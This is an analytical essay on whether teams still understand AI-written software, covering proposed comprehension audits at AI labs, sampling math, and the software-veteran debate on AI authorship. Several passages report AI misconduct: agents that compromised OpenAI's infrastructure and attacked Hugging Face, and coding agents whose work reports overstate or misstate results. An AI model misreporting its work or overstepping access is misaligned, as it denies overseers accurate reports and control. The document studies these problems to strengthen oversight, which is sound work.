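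For *recovery*, the laboratories have the code, the records of past runs and agents that can search both. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the machines. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging option responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took two hours instead of the usual two or three days, and afterwards people could say exactly what had gone wrong.

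This kind of recovery needs a model that the staff can trust. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its own agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service that ran training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. After such an incident, engineers have good reason to check an agent's account of the system, and they need colleagues who can help them do it. OpenAI later asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 percent of their team. In a team of ten, that would mean losing four people the others could have asked.

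## Comprehension audits as a test of what a team understands

The laboratories publish how much work they give to AI, but not how well their staff can explain that work. Bodkin and colleagues propose a *comprehension audit*, in which outside auditors question the people responsible for a piece of work to find out whether they can explain it. They also propose that a laboratory hold back any release that depends on work these people cannot explain.

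People are poor judges of whether they understand their work, so asking staff can't replace an audit, even though it would be less work. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on university mathematics, cites research that found only a weak correlation between students' confidence in their grasp of technical material and their measured understanding. Supervising agents may also make matters worse. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing an agent often demands more than its user can keep up with, and that a person in the loop helps only if they can independently see what is happening in it.

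### From selection to examination

The auditors work with the laboratory for months and learn its code and methods much as new engineers would. They follow its plans, experiments, code changes and upcoming releases, and pick out *contributions*, which are meaningful pieces of work that a person or team is responsible for, such as a new mix of training data or an experiment and its conclusions. A contribution may consist of hundreds of code changes or agent runs. Whoever directed the work and accepted the result is responsible for all of it, no matter how much of it AI did.

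Auditors choose some contributions at random and others because they are important or show warning signs, such as the team producing far more code while its reviewers comment less. They study each contribution without telling the team. If they find little risk or good evidence that the team understands it, they can drop the audit and record why, unless they chose the contribution at random.

Otherwise they call a meeting at short notice. Bodkin and colleagues do not set a number of days, but they say the team must not have time to learn what it should already have known. If the meeting does not happen in time, the laboratory faces the same restrictions as after a failure until the meeting takes place.

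The meeting resembles a thesis defence and might last up to 90 minutes. The auditors ask what the work does, why the team designed it that way, what it depends on and how it can fail. Contributors may use an AI assistant to find and display code, but not to analyse it or compose answers. They must say when an answer rests on something they learned later, because the auditors grade what the team understood when it approved the work.

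| Required depth | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Architecture and design, how the software behaves, and the process the team followed |
| Familiarity | Key findings and the analysis of results |
| No more than is usual in the industry | The model's internals and the root causes of its behaviour |

For each important aspect of the work, at least one contributor must be able to answer the audit's questions, but different people can answer different ones. Bodkin and colleagues think it unreasonable to expect one person to answer everything when research is so collaborative, so they set a standard for distributed understanding.

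### Grades and the halt to releases

A team passes, passes conditionally or fails, and a single critical gap is enough to fail it. Auditors can give a conditional pass when the gap is in a less critical part, or when the person who understood something has left. For an important system, Bodkin and colleagues consider two months a reasonable time for the remaining staff to relearn what that person knew, though Naur would have doubted that they could do so from documents.

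After a failure, the laboratory must pause every release that depends on the contribution, including releases for internal use, until the team has closed the gap and the auditors have checked that it is closed. If failures recur, the responsible unit loses its authority to release anything, and the laboratory must withdraw affected releases and add safeguards. Teams can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in place during the appeal.

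Two fictional cases, which Claude drafted and Bodkin and colleagues edited, show how the grading works. In the first, a team has built a program that trains many versions of a model, combines several test results for each into one score, and passes the best version on to other teams. Agents wrote about 70 percent of the code, and the team reviewed every change. The team's leader explains the design well. When an auditor asks what happens to a training run that stops early, he says the program excludes it. The auditor asks to see where, and a colleague finds that the program fills in each missing result with the median of the completed runs. A version that was never tested for safety could therefore receive the median safety score and be chosen as the best. Nobody knows whether this has happened, and the team fails the audit.

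In the second case, an engineer saw a benchmark result swing by six points, reran the test on another machine with a new random seed, and reported the normal result from the second run. He can list the likely causes but doesn't know which one was responsible, and he can't justify discarding the first run. He passes, with a recommendation to be more rigorous, because Bodkin and colleagues want to separate poor judgement from poor understanding. The two are hard to separate here, because the engineer believed without good grounds that the fault could not affect his reported figures, and predicting a fault's effects is a large part of understanding a system.

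### Why model internals are exempt

Auditors require only the understanding of deep learning that is common in the industry, because if they asked why a large model behaves as it does, every team would fail and the grades wouldn't distinguish between them. If researchers learn to trace a behaviour to particular weights, auditors can start asking about that, but the pass mark will fall if the whole industry comes to rely on AI to explain its models.

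The exemption excludes the most important question about a finished model, which is what it will do when people use it. A team could explain every line of its training code without knowing whether the model will deceive its users. Bodkin and colleagues accept this limit and describe the audits as an early warning and a brake that do not make automated research safe.

A team's knowledge of how it trained and tested a model is still worth auditing, because people judge a model largely by its training and testing. Auditors can ask, for example, whether training and evaluation share a scoring program, or what the team did about a strange result. A pass is therefore evidence of how well the team knows its training and testing, and only indirect evidence about the model.

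### How many audits are enough

Auditors can examine only a small sample. Suppose that a share p of all contributions would fail. One chosen at random passes with probability 1 − p. If the results are independent, n of them all pass with probability (1 − p)^n, so

chance of finding at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If a quarter of contributions would fail, 17 audits find at least one failure with probability 1 − 0.75^17, or 99.2 percent. If only 5 percent would fail, it takes 90 audits to get 1 − 0.95^90, or 99.0 percent. Bodkin and colleagues give the number of audits needed for three levels of confidence:

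| Share that would fail | 50% chance of finding one | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

It is reasonable to assume that audit results are independent if auditors draw each contribution separately from the whole laboratory, but not if they take several from the same team, because people who have stopped reading their agents' code have probably stopped on all their projects. Suppose a quarter of teams would fail every audit and the rest would pass every one. Seventeen audits spread over only five teams would then have a 76 percent chance (1 − 0.75^5) of finding at least one failure.

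The formula also assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If they noticed only half, 17 audits would find at least one failure about 90 percent of the time when 25 percent of contributions would fail. Passing 17 audits in a row also doesn't rule out a lower failure rate. If a tenth of contributions would fail, all 17 audits would still pass about one time in six.

Random audits are well suited to detecting a general decline in understanding, which is what Bodkin and colleagues designed them to do. They are much worse at finding one dangerous gap. Two of the PW4098's 569 interfaces had by far the worst consequences, and a random check of 90 interfaces would include at least one of them only 29 percent of the time. To find such gaps, auditors have to follow warning signs or know which parts could do the most harm.

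### Reactor operators and pilots

Bodkin and colleagues note that nuclear operators and pilots already have to demonstrate their understanding. In the United States, a reactor operator must pass a written examination and an operating test that includes handling simulated faults in a copy of the control room. A pilot takes a written test, answers an examiner's questions face to face, and then flies with the examiner.

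These examinations test whether a person can operate a machine that other people designed. The auditors would instead test, after the work was done, whether a group can explain something it made itself. Another difference, which Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge, is that the older examinations cover systems whose principles are well understood, which is not true of large AI models.

The simulator is the part of the operator exam most worth borrowing. An operator who can describe the cooling system may still freeze or misread the instruments when a pump stops, so examiners watch what the operator does. People mostly talk in a comprehension audit, but auditors could also plant a fault in a copy of the training code and watch the team look for it.

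Licensing also has limits as a test of understanding. The pilots of Lion Air flight 610 were licensed, but an examiner could hardly have asked them about MCAS because Boeing had left it out of the manual. Auditors who read and understand a laboratory's code are better able to find such an omission.

### Other proposals

Storey suggests a simpler rule, that at least one person on a team should fully understand each AI-written change before it ships. This is stricter than an audit because it covers every change and requires at least one person to understand each. But Storey offers no way to test this understanding, and it is unclear how much "fully" covers. In the clinic, the plumber fully understood the new pump itself, but not how it would affect the water level during the sensor's delay. A team could also follow the rule by having a different person understand each change, yet have nobody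 who knows how the changes work together.

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, define a *Cognitive Integrity Threshold* as the minimum understanding a person in a given job must keep for their oversight of AI to be meaningful. The person must be able to check more than whether an answer sounds right, reconstruct the reasoning under time pressure, and recognise when to stop and call in someone else. Strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in another. A programmer may forget a language's syntax, but must still know which conditions the program must always satisfy and how it can fail.

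Lin and colleagues want institutions to check this regularly without AI help, for example by asking programmers to diagnose a planted bug. If people fall short, the institution should redesign the tool, narrow the job or give the responsibility to somebody who can carry it. Bodkin and colleagues build on this idea by adding the outside auditors, the grades and the halt to releases.

Lin and colleagues also claim that oversight often collapses suddenly once understanding falls below the threshold. They do not measure where the threshold lies in any job. The experiments on programmers described earlier mostly found modest losses, though their tasks were too small to reveal a collapse. An audit would be useful even if oversight declined gradually, just as a driving test is useful even though the risk of a crash does not jump at the pass mark.

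*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. The *oversight gap* is the difference between how much oversight the process needs and how much people achieve. AI can widen the gap by producing more work to check, or narrow it by giving researchers more time and better tools for checking.

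Chan and colleagues propose several ways to track the gap. A company could instruct an AI system to sabotage experiments in a test environment and count how often monitors notice. It could record how researchers spend their time, survey them on AI's part in major decisions, and list the actions that AI may take without approval. It could also track defects in AI-produced work according to how closely people reviewed it. Chan and colleagues consider this last measure the most laborious, partly because researchers may disagree about what counts as a defect in an analysis.

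None of these measures tests what anyone understands. Bodkin and colleagues add that defect counts come late and that a company can't use them to decide when to stop. But defects are closer to what people care about. A fluent explanation matters only if teams that can give one also make fewer serious mistakes or fix them sooner. A laboratory that used both methods could check whether work that failed an audit later turned out to have more defects.

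### Cramming and blame

Engineers given two days' notice of an audit could use the time to have Claude explain their own code to them. To guard against this, Bodkin and colleagues rely on the short notice, follow-up questions, and records from the time of the work. The records may be the best protection, because engineers can quickly learn what the code does, but if nobody made a decision at the time, they cannot go back and make it.

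Cramming produces some understanding, so it may be useful for the work under audit. But it makes the result a poor measure of what the team understands, because the team learns only the contribution the auditors picked, and everyone then assumes it understands the rest equally well. Bodkin and colleagues could estimate how much this matters by giving some engineers the same notice to prepare for questions about work they had no part in. If those engineers also passed, the audit would be measuring how fast people learn.

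A second worry is that engineers will take the blame for a system when their employer pressed them to build it faster than they could understand it. Bodkin and colleagues reply that the whole group is responsible, that a failure leads to repairs rather than discipline, and that the laboratory must forbid retaliation. Lin and colleagues go further, arguing that if a job makes understanding impossible, responsibility should pass to whoever designed the job.

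These protections will be hard to keep when a failed audit delays a release that hundreds of colleagues have worked on. Boeing's authorised representatives had a legal role in protecting the public, but some still worried about what would happen if they reported pressure. The proposal also relies on accountability to make staff study their work more carefully, citing a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable checked automated advice more. That effect will probably be weaker if failing an audit has few personal consequences.

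### Interactions between pieces of work

Within a contribution, the audit mostly does test integration, even though only one person has to understand each aspect. The auditors ask how components work together and what each depends on, and the team fails if nobody can answer a question about an important interaction. The fictional program that filled in missing scores had such an interaction, since the danger came from how its scoring affected its choice of the best version.

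Audits are a much less reliable test of whether people understand how their contributions interact. Each team on the PW4098 might have passed an audit of its own component, and so might the plumber, the electrician and the programmer at the clinic. An auditor can invite an expert from another team, but must first suspect that the other team's work matters.

Gathering the whole team for an audit is not enough if members only take turns answering. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) notes that collective understanding requires usable connections between a stored answer and people's abilities, and the same is true of an answer that a colleague knows. Auditors could test those connections by asking the group a question that no one member can answer alone, such as what would happen to the safety evaluations if the data team removed a certain kind of text, and listening to how the group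 works it out.

An audit could also cover a path through the system. The definition of a contribution depends on purpose and effect, so it could perhaps include everything that carries a reward signal from the task, through the scoring program, to the final evaluation. This would resemble the work of the Pratt & Whitney teams that followed a load through the engine. Auditors might become good at tracing such paths, since they see many teams' work and each team mostly sees its own.

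### Cost, competition and a pilot

Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take two auditors about three months, or roughly 1,000 hours in total and 45 hours per audit. The laboratory's staff would spend about 150 hours, including 132 for four people to attend 22 meetings of 90 minutes. The estimate leaves out training the auditors and giving them access, and a pilot would not halt any releases. In a binding scheme, the largest burdens would be delayed releases and the time engineers spend studying their agents' work so that they can pass, although the scheme's purpose is to make them do this studying.

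Reading the evidence may cost more than the meetings. When METR investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, its small team had about 1,300 transcripts to review, some of them millions of words or word fragments long. Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that METR spent roughly $400,000 using AI to analyse them. A comprehension audit covers less, but its auditors may also use AI to prepare. They could then have the same shallow grasp of the work that they are supposed to detect in others, so Bodkin and colleagues want the review board to watch for auditors who depend too much on AI.

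Competition gives a laboratory reason to weaken any rule that could stop a release while its rivals continue. The laboratory could ask for easier questions, a smaller sample or friendlier auditors. Bodkin and colleagues think the best protection is a legal requirement that covers all the leading laboratories, with auditors the laboratories do not choose. On auditors' access, they draw on *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026), which sets out four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits to continuous checks designed to withstand deception. The second level would let auditors stay for months and interview staff.

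Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily promised to admit *embedded evaluators*, outside experts who work inside the company. They could conduct comprehension audits, but neither promise includes testing what staff understand. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first evaluator and will pay it directly, although the two companies already have a joint business group. Other evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratory they assess. An auditor in Accenture's position would have to be willing to halt an important business partner's release.

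Nobody had tried a comprehension audit at a laboratory when Bodkin and colleagues published the proposal in October 2026, and no pilot appears to have been announced since. One of their criteria for a successful pilot is that two auditors grading separately agree at least 90 percent of the time. That would show that the grading was consistent, but both auditors could still be too lenient. Bodkin and colleagues concede that if the pilot found few gaps, nobody could tell whether the staff understood their work well or the auditors had asked the wrong questions. Auditors could learn more by including a few pieces of work with a gap they already knew about and seeing whether colleagues who had not been told could find it.

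## Whether AI authorship breaks distributed understanding

An audit could show that nobody on a team can explain the team's work, but it couldn't show whether AI caused this, because teams had gaps in their understanding long before AI wrote code. In February 2026, several software veterans argued about this on LinkedIn, and Lorin Hochstein collected their posts on his blog, Surfing Complexity.

Simon Wardley, a business strategist, objects to building things without understanding how they work. In a comment under Hochstein's post, he responds to the argument that executives have never read code either. He says an executive relies on a chain of people in which the chief technology officer can read code, the engineering managers used to write it, and the senior developers review what the juniors write. The executive delegates attention, but somebody in the chain still understands the code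 or could recover that understanding with effort. Wardley thinks developers who use AI delegate the understanding as well. The model can produce a plausible explanation of code it has already written, but he thinks there is no reasoning behind it to recover and that nobody learns from the work.

Bruce Perens, who wrote the Open Source Definition, thinks what Wardley fears has in a sense already happened. According to Hochstein, Perens points to processors and operating systems so complex that many developers have no idea how they really work. Adam Jacob, who co-founded the software company Chef, accepts that AI takes developers further from the underlying mechanisms, but thinks it is useful enough to justify the risk. Hochstein says they are all correct. One of his readers asks how he knows the benefits exceed the risks, and the post contains no evidence on that.

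The software developer Tristan Isham claims only that somebody once knew each part, which is more modest than Wardley's claim. Isham's version allows for the staff turnover Langdon described, because the person who knew a part may have left years ago.

Perens and Wardley disagree less than they seem to, because Perens is talking about what individual developers don't know and Wardley about what nobody in the chain knows. A web programmer can misunderstand processors for a whole career without harm, as long as somebody at Intel understands them.

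### The argument step by step

The position that Wardley and Isham share can be set out as five premises and a conclusion. The wording is this reference's own.

1. A group understands a system only if, for each part that matters, some member understands that part or could come to understand it.
2. When a person writes a part, at least one person understands it at the time.
3. When an AI model writes a part, there may never be a person who understands it.
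4. A part that nobody ever understood is harder to recover than a part whose author has left.
5. The model cannot take the author's place in the group.

Therefore, the more of a system AI writes, the less any group understands it.

The opening premise is hard to deny, but it depends on the words "could come to understand it". Wardley needs them because many companies run old code that none of their staff can currently explain. But the same words also cover AI-written code, which people can read. Wardley therefore has to show that understanding would be harder to recover for AI-written code, not merely that nobody understands it today.

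Isham's claim that somebody once knew each part has exceptions. No person ever knew why a synthesis tool chose each gate in a processor, and whoever drew up the Pentium's division table misunderstood its upper edge. The 737 MAX is a more important exception. Boeing's engineers knew how MCAS worked, but nobody knew how an airline crew would cope when it misfired. Human authors usually know how a part works and why they designed it that way, but they often don't know how it will affect the rest of the system. AI authorship therefore removes less understanding than Isham's claim suggests.

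There may never be a person who understands a part written by AI, but this isn't inevitable. The programmers in Oertel's experiment learned a good deal about the code they got from a chatbot. One of Hochstein's readers describes the change as one of habit, in which the people who were supposed to know a part have found out that they don't have to.

### Forgotten parts and parts nobody ever understood

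When colleagues can no longer reach an author, they can still assume she had a reason for an odd choice and try to find it. That assumption is less reliable if a model made the choice, because the model may have copied a number that is common in similar programs.

Suppose that a model, not an electrician, had chosen the 30-second delay on the clinic's tank sensor, and a programmer wants to shorten it. She needs to know what the delay does, but not strictly why the model chose it. She can find out what it does by shortening it and watching the pump switch on and off with every ripple. But if she tests it while the water is calm, she will see nothing wrong. With the electrician's note about ripples, she would have known to test it in rippling water.

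People can therefore work out what a part does about as well whether nobody ever understood it or people once did and forgot. But if nobody ever understood it, they have less to guide them to the conditions that matter. This difference can be small, because a team that saves its requests, its tests and the record of the model's session may know more about an AI-written part than anyone now knows about the Pentium's table.

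Recovery also needs people with the skill to do it. Lions could explain the Unix kernel because he knew how to read such code. According to an article quoted on the programmers' forum Hacker News, organisations may now lose knowledge "not just through attrition but through insufficient formation", because new engineers can produce working changes without the deep comprehension their predecessors had to develop. *Fragments* (2026), a post on Martin Fowler's website, lists "a real apprenticeship crisis" among the main findings of a retreat held by the software consultancy Thoughtworks. Both are practitioners' opinions, and neither includes measurements. If they are right, the damage will show only when today's senior engineers retire.

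### Keeping only the design

Many developers expect to hand over the code to AI and keep the design. Zietsman's *Wardley Was Right* describes Wardley's later view that software engineers will be left with the job of making sure somebody still understands a billion lines of code, although other hands wrote it and no engineer is able to read it. Zietsman at first replied that executable specifications, descriptions that a computer can run as tests, would make reading the code unnecessary, but he now agrees with Wardley.

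Handing the details to an AI can help a person understand the whole project. In a Hacker News discussion of Hochstein's post, a programmer with 30 years' experience says that he used to lose track of his aim while setting up routine code, and that with Claude he can keep the core of the project in his head. But another programmer feels his "situational awareness slipping". He points out that developers who barely understood the business at least knew how to turn its requirements into code, and could push back when a requirement made no sense. A developer who understands neither the code nor its purpose can't push back in this way.

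In the engineering cases, people with a view of the whole system were repeatedly wrong about things they could have learned only from the details. The PW4098's experts were wrong about some interfaces, and the 737 MAX's chief engineer was wrong about MCAS.

AI-written code produces the same kind of error. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to keep certain saved sessions out of a list. The agent added a filter, the recorded tests passed, and it reported that the filter removed those sessions. But in one situation the program returned before collecting the information the filter needed, so the filter did nothing. A person who knew only the design would have believed the filter always worked.

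Understanding the design is enough as long as the interfaces include everything that matters, or someone who knows the details points out what they omit. If only an agent has worked through the details, the designer depends on what it reports.

### Asking the AI

A strong reply to Wardley is that the model can be the one that understands the system. BNR had only one George, but a model can answer every programmer at once, at any hour, and it doesn't retire. It can also read an entire codebase far faster than a new employee could. No employee has read all of a large system, so the model may understand more of it than anyone on the staff.

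The reply is strongest on integration. A model that had read the manuals for the clinic's pump, sensor and tank could have done the missing calculation without being asked. At Pratt & Whitney, it could have read every component team's documents and pointed out the interfaces that the teams had not discussed.

Wardley can't rule the model out by definition either, because anything that can reliably explain a system and predict the effects of a change understands that system. Boyd also requires a group's members to recognise their shared goal, but a programmer who asks about the switch needs the right answer, whether or not its source cares about the project.

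To do George's job, a model would need to have the answers, report them truthfully, and retain its knowledge between sessions. Its mistakes would have to differ from those of whoever wrote the code, and somebody would have to be accountable for its output.

Models already meet the competence requirement for many questions, as the laboratories' own use of them suggests. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that a language model has no internal place where claims can be "tested, withdrawn, or defended", and so produces plausible claims rather than ones that hold up. That may be true of a model answering from its training alone, but an agent can run the program, see that its claim was wrong and withdraw it. These tests have the advantage of taking place outside the model, where people can inspect them.

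### Whether agents report their work truthfully

An agent's explanation is useful only if it matches what the agent did and what the code does. Yang and colleagues checked 435 reports that coding agents had given to developers, comparing each claim with the session record. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of the reports (37 percent). A typical report made about six claims that the researchers could confirm or refute, so a report with one unfaithful claim was still mostly accurate.

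"Unfaithful" here includes claims the record did not support, some of which may have been true. In one case, an agent reported that the production system was "deployed and healthy". The system was healthy but was still running the old version. In another, an agent said that new code ensured some database tables would exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. When challenged, the agent looked again and found that its code threw away every instruction for creating the tables.

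Yang and colleagues also studied 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user objected. Over two thirds overstated what the work had achieved. Only 12 percent were faulty technical explanations, but these matter most to anyone who wants to replace George. In one case, an agent was trying to find out why an audio player was silent. A helper agent suggested that one component might not be receiving sound. The final report stated as fact that the component carried no audio, although no test result had pointed to that component specifically.

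Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, found that across 5,851 sessions, an agent's final message referred to about one in eleven of its actions. A summary should leave things out, but reports were no fuller in the sessions that later needed human correction, so a reader can't tell from the level of detail that something went wrong. As an agent's actions departed from its original plan, its reports also moved closer to that plan. A developer who relies on the summary is therefore most likely to be misled when the work did not go as intended.

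Other evidence is more favourable. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, found that only 1.7 percent of 23,247 agent-written pull requests had descriptions that badly mismatched the code. The rate varied by tool, from 0.4 percent for Devin to 8.7 percent for GitHub Copilot. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) compared the meaning of descriptions with the code changes and found that agents' descriptions matched slightly better than people's, scoring 0.94 against 0.93 on one measure.

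These results are compatible with Yang's because the studies measured different things. Gong's score compares a description with the amount of code, the types of file and the kind of task, so it would not detect a fix that doesn't work. It also detected only about 55 percent of the bad descriptions in a sample checked by hand. Together, the studies suggest that agents are fairly reliable when they say which code they changed, but much less reliable when they say what that code does. Engineers have more need of reliable claims about what the code does, since they can see for themselves which files have changed.

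The unfavourable evidence has limits too. Yang and Kraishan both used SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions, 83 percent of which come from one product, Claude Code. Nobody has checked human engineers' progress reports against a log of everything they did, so it is unclear how much worse the agents are than people.

### Memory, checking and responsibility

George remembered last month's questions, but an agent starting a new session has only the notes from earlier sessions, which can contain false reports. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that created four new to-do files and reported that the number of pending items had gone from 6 to 14. The correct total was 10, but the wrong figure was also in the project's status file, where a later session would have found it. A developer on Hacker News has his agent keep a file recording each request and the reason for it. This preserves the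 information most often lost, but not why the agent chose one solution over another, unless the agent also records that accurately.

One AI can check another's claims, but how well depends on what it looks for. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model judge whether the session log supported agents' claims, and it accepted 37 of 63 that a human coder had rejected. Yang and colleagues did better with a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which caught 60 percent of unfaithful claims when simply asked to find them and 87 percent when given a guide to the usual kinds of false claim. The guide came from the same collection of sessions as the test, so it may work less well elsewhere. An AI checker can also miss the same problems as the author, as with the reviewers of Bun, so a team learns more from a check that relies on something outside both models, such as a test on the real machine.

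Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine can't testify at all, because nobody can hold it responsible for what it says. They draw on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that to assert something is to commit yourself to defending it with reasons and to acting accordingly. In his example, a two-year-old walks into a room and announces that the house is on fire but has no thought of leaving, so the child has said the words without asserting anything. Sparrow and Flenady add that only someone whom others can hold responsible can take on such a commitment. They conclude that a machine's outputs justify belief only where one or more people accept responsibility for them.

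The conclusion is too strong if it means that an output alone is never evidence. A thermometer makes no assertions, but a nurse who has seen it agree with other thermometers a hundred times has good reason to believe its reading. Sparrow and Flenady could reply that the makers stand behind the thermometer, but the nurse would still have her evidence if the makers went bankrupt. A user can treat a model's answer the same way, as an instrument reading whose value as evidence depends on the model's record with similar questions.

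*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) observes that in practice people treat AI systems as informants, accepting their word on facts and analysis much as they would a person's. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026) calls such systems "pseudoexperts" and points out that people have to choose between them much as they choose between human experts. But a developer who takes a model's word skips the testing that an instrument such as a thermometer needs, and gets none of the commitment a witness gives. People who assert something in public are expected to stake some reputation on it, as *LLM-generated text is not testimony* stresses, and George had his reputation at BNR to lose.

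*Credible LLMs* (2025) proposes the sensible rule that AI advice should add to a person's own reasons and never replace them. A programmer who follows it asks the model why the pump keeps switching, then watches the pump to check the answer. Because she has checked, her colleagues have some reason to trust what she tells them. If she passes on the answer unchecked, she is in the position of Hardwig's layman, and so is everyone who relies on her.

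So the premise that a model can't take the author's place is only partly true. A model can supply much of the missing coverage, and perhaps more integration than any group of people, if somebody tests its answers and takes responsibility for them. The argument's conclusion still holds for teams that used to gain understanding as a by-product of writing the code and now have no other way to gain it. A team can keep its understanding if it uses some of the time AI saves for learning and testing.

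### A fault that crosses several parts

The following illustration is this reference's own, and the numbers are invented. Suppose that a company's staff understand any given part of a system with probability c, and that a fault involves k parts. If the chances are independent, the probability that somebody understands every part involved is

c × c × … × c = c^k

| Chance for each part | 2 parts | 5 parts | 10 parts |
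|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 77% | 60% |
| 85% | 72% | 44% | 20% |
| 70% | 49% | 17% | 3% |

When a fault spans five parts, a drop from 95 to 70 percent means the company goes from usually having all the people it needs to usually lacking at least one. The drop looks tolerable to a manager who asks about only one part at a time.

Gaps in understanding will probably cluster by team, as audit results do, instead of being independent as assumed above. If 70 percent of teams understand all their parts and the rest understand none, the staff can fully explain 70 percent of faults within one team, but still only 17 percent of faults that cross five teams. The gaps would then mainly limit the staff's ability to explain faults between teams, where Pratt & Whitney's engineers already talked least.

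Faults also aren't random, because people are more likely to break a part that nobody understands. This would push the true figure below the one in the table. On the other hand, someone may be able to learn a missing part in an afternoon, in which case the company loses little time. And even when each part has someone who understands it, nobody may combine what they know, as happened at the clinic.

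### The six cases compared

| | Coverage | Integration | Access | Answerability | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engine | Strong | Gaps between groups | Strong | Clear for components, less so for interfaces | Good, with most of the previous team still there |
| 737 MAX | Good for the software, missing for crews' reactions | Failed | Poor between Boeing and the FAA | Weakened by company pressure | Good, from Boeing's documents |
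| Processors | Good for designs and tools, none for individual gates | Failed on timing | Poor for outsiders such as Nicely | Good, though Intel resisted at first | Good for what a circuit does, poor for why |
| Operating systems | Often only one or two people per project | Depends on a few senior maintainers | Good while maintainers have time | Strong in Linux, absent for xz's Jia Tan | Uncertain |
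| AI-written software | Varies with how much people read | Hardly measured | Instant from the model, uncertain from people | A person approves but may not understand | Good for Bun, poor for Storey's students |
| AI laboratories | Unknown | Unknown | Good, but the person may not know | Formal | Good if staff can trust the model |

Software can check a processor's gates against an exact description, but it can't check AI-written code against a request in English.

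Integration failed in the engine, the airliner and the processor, all of which people designed, so AI did not create that weakness.

On the 737 MAX, some people had knowledge that the FAA couldn't get from them. A developer with an AI model can always get an answer, but may not be able to find anyone who knows whether it is right.

A Linux patch and an AI-written change at a company can both carry a person's name, but the name is evidence of quality only if that person studied the code.

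Boeing's investigators had documents and Bun's engineers have the old program, while Storey's students had no earlier version and no record of their reasons.

The engine and the airliner changed over years, whereas AI-written software changes daily. On Downer's account, this faster change would make the software less reliable even if its developers understood it equally well.

The two entries for the laboratories are marked "unknown" because evidence is lacking, not because the laboratories did badly. The engine's gaps are known because Pratt & Whitney let outsiders question 57 of its teams, and no AI laboratory has yet published anything similar.
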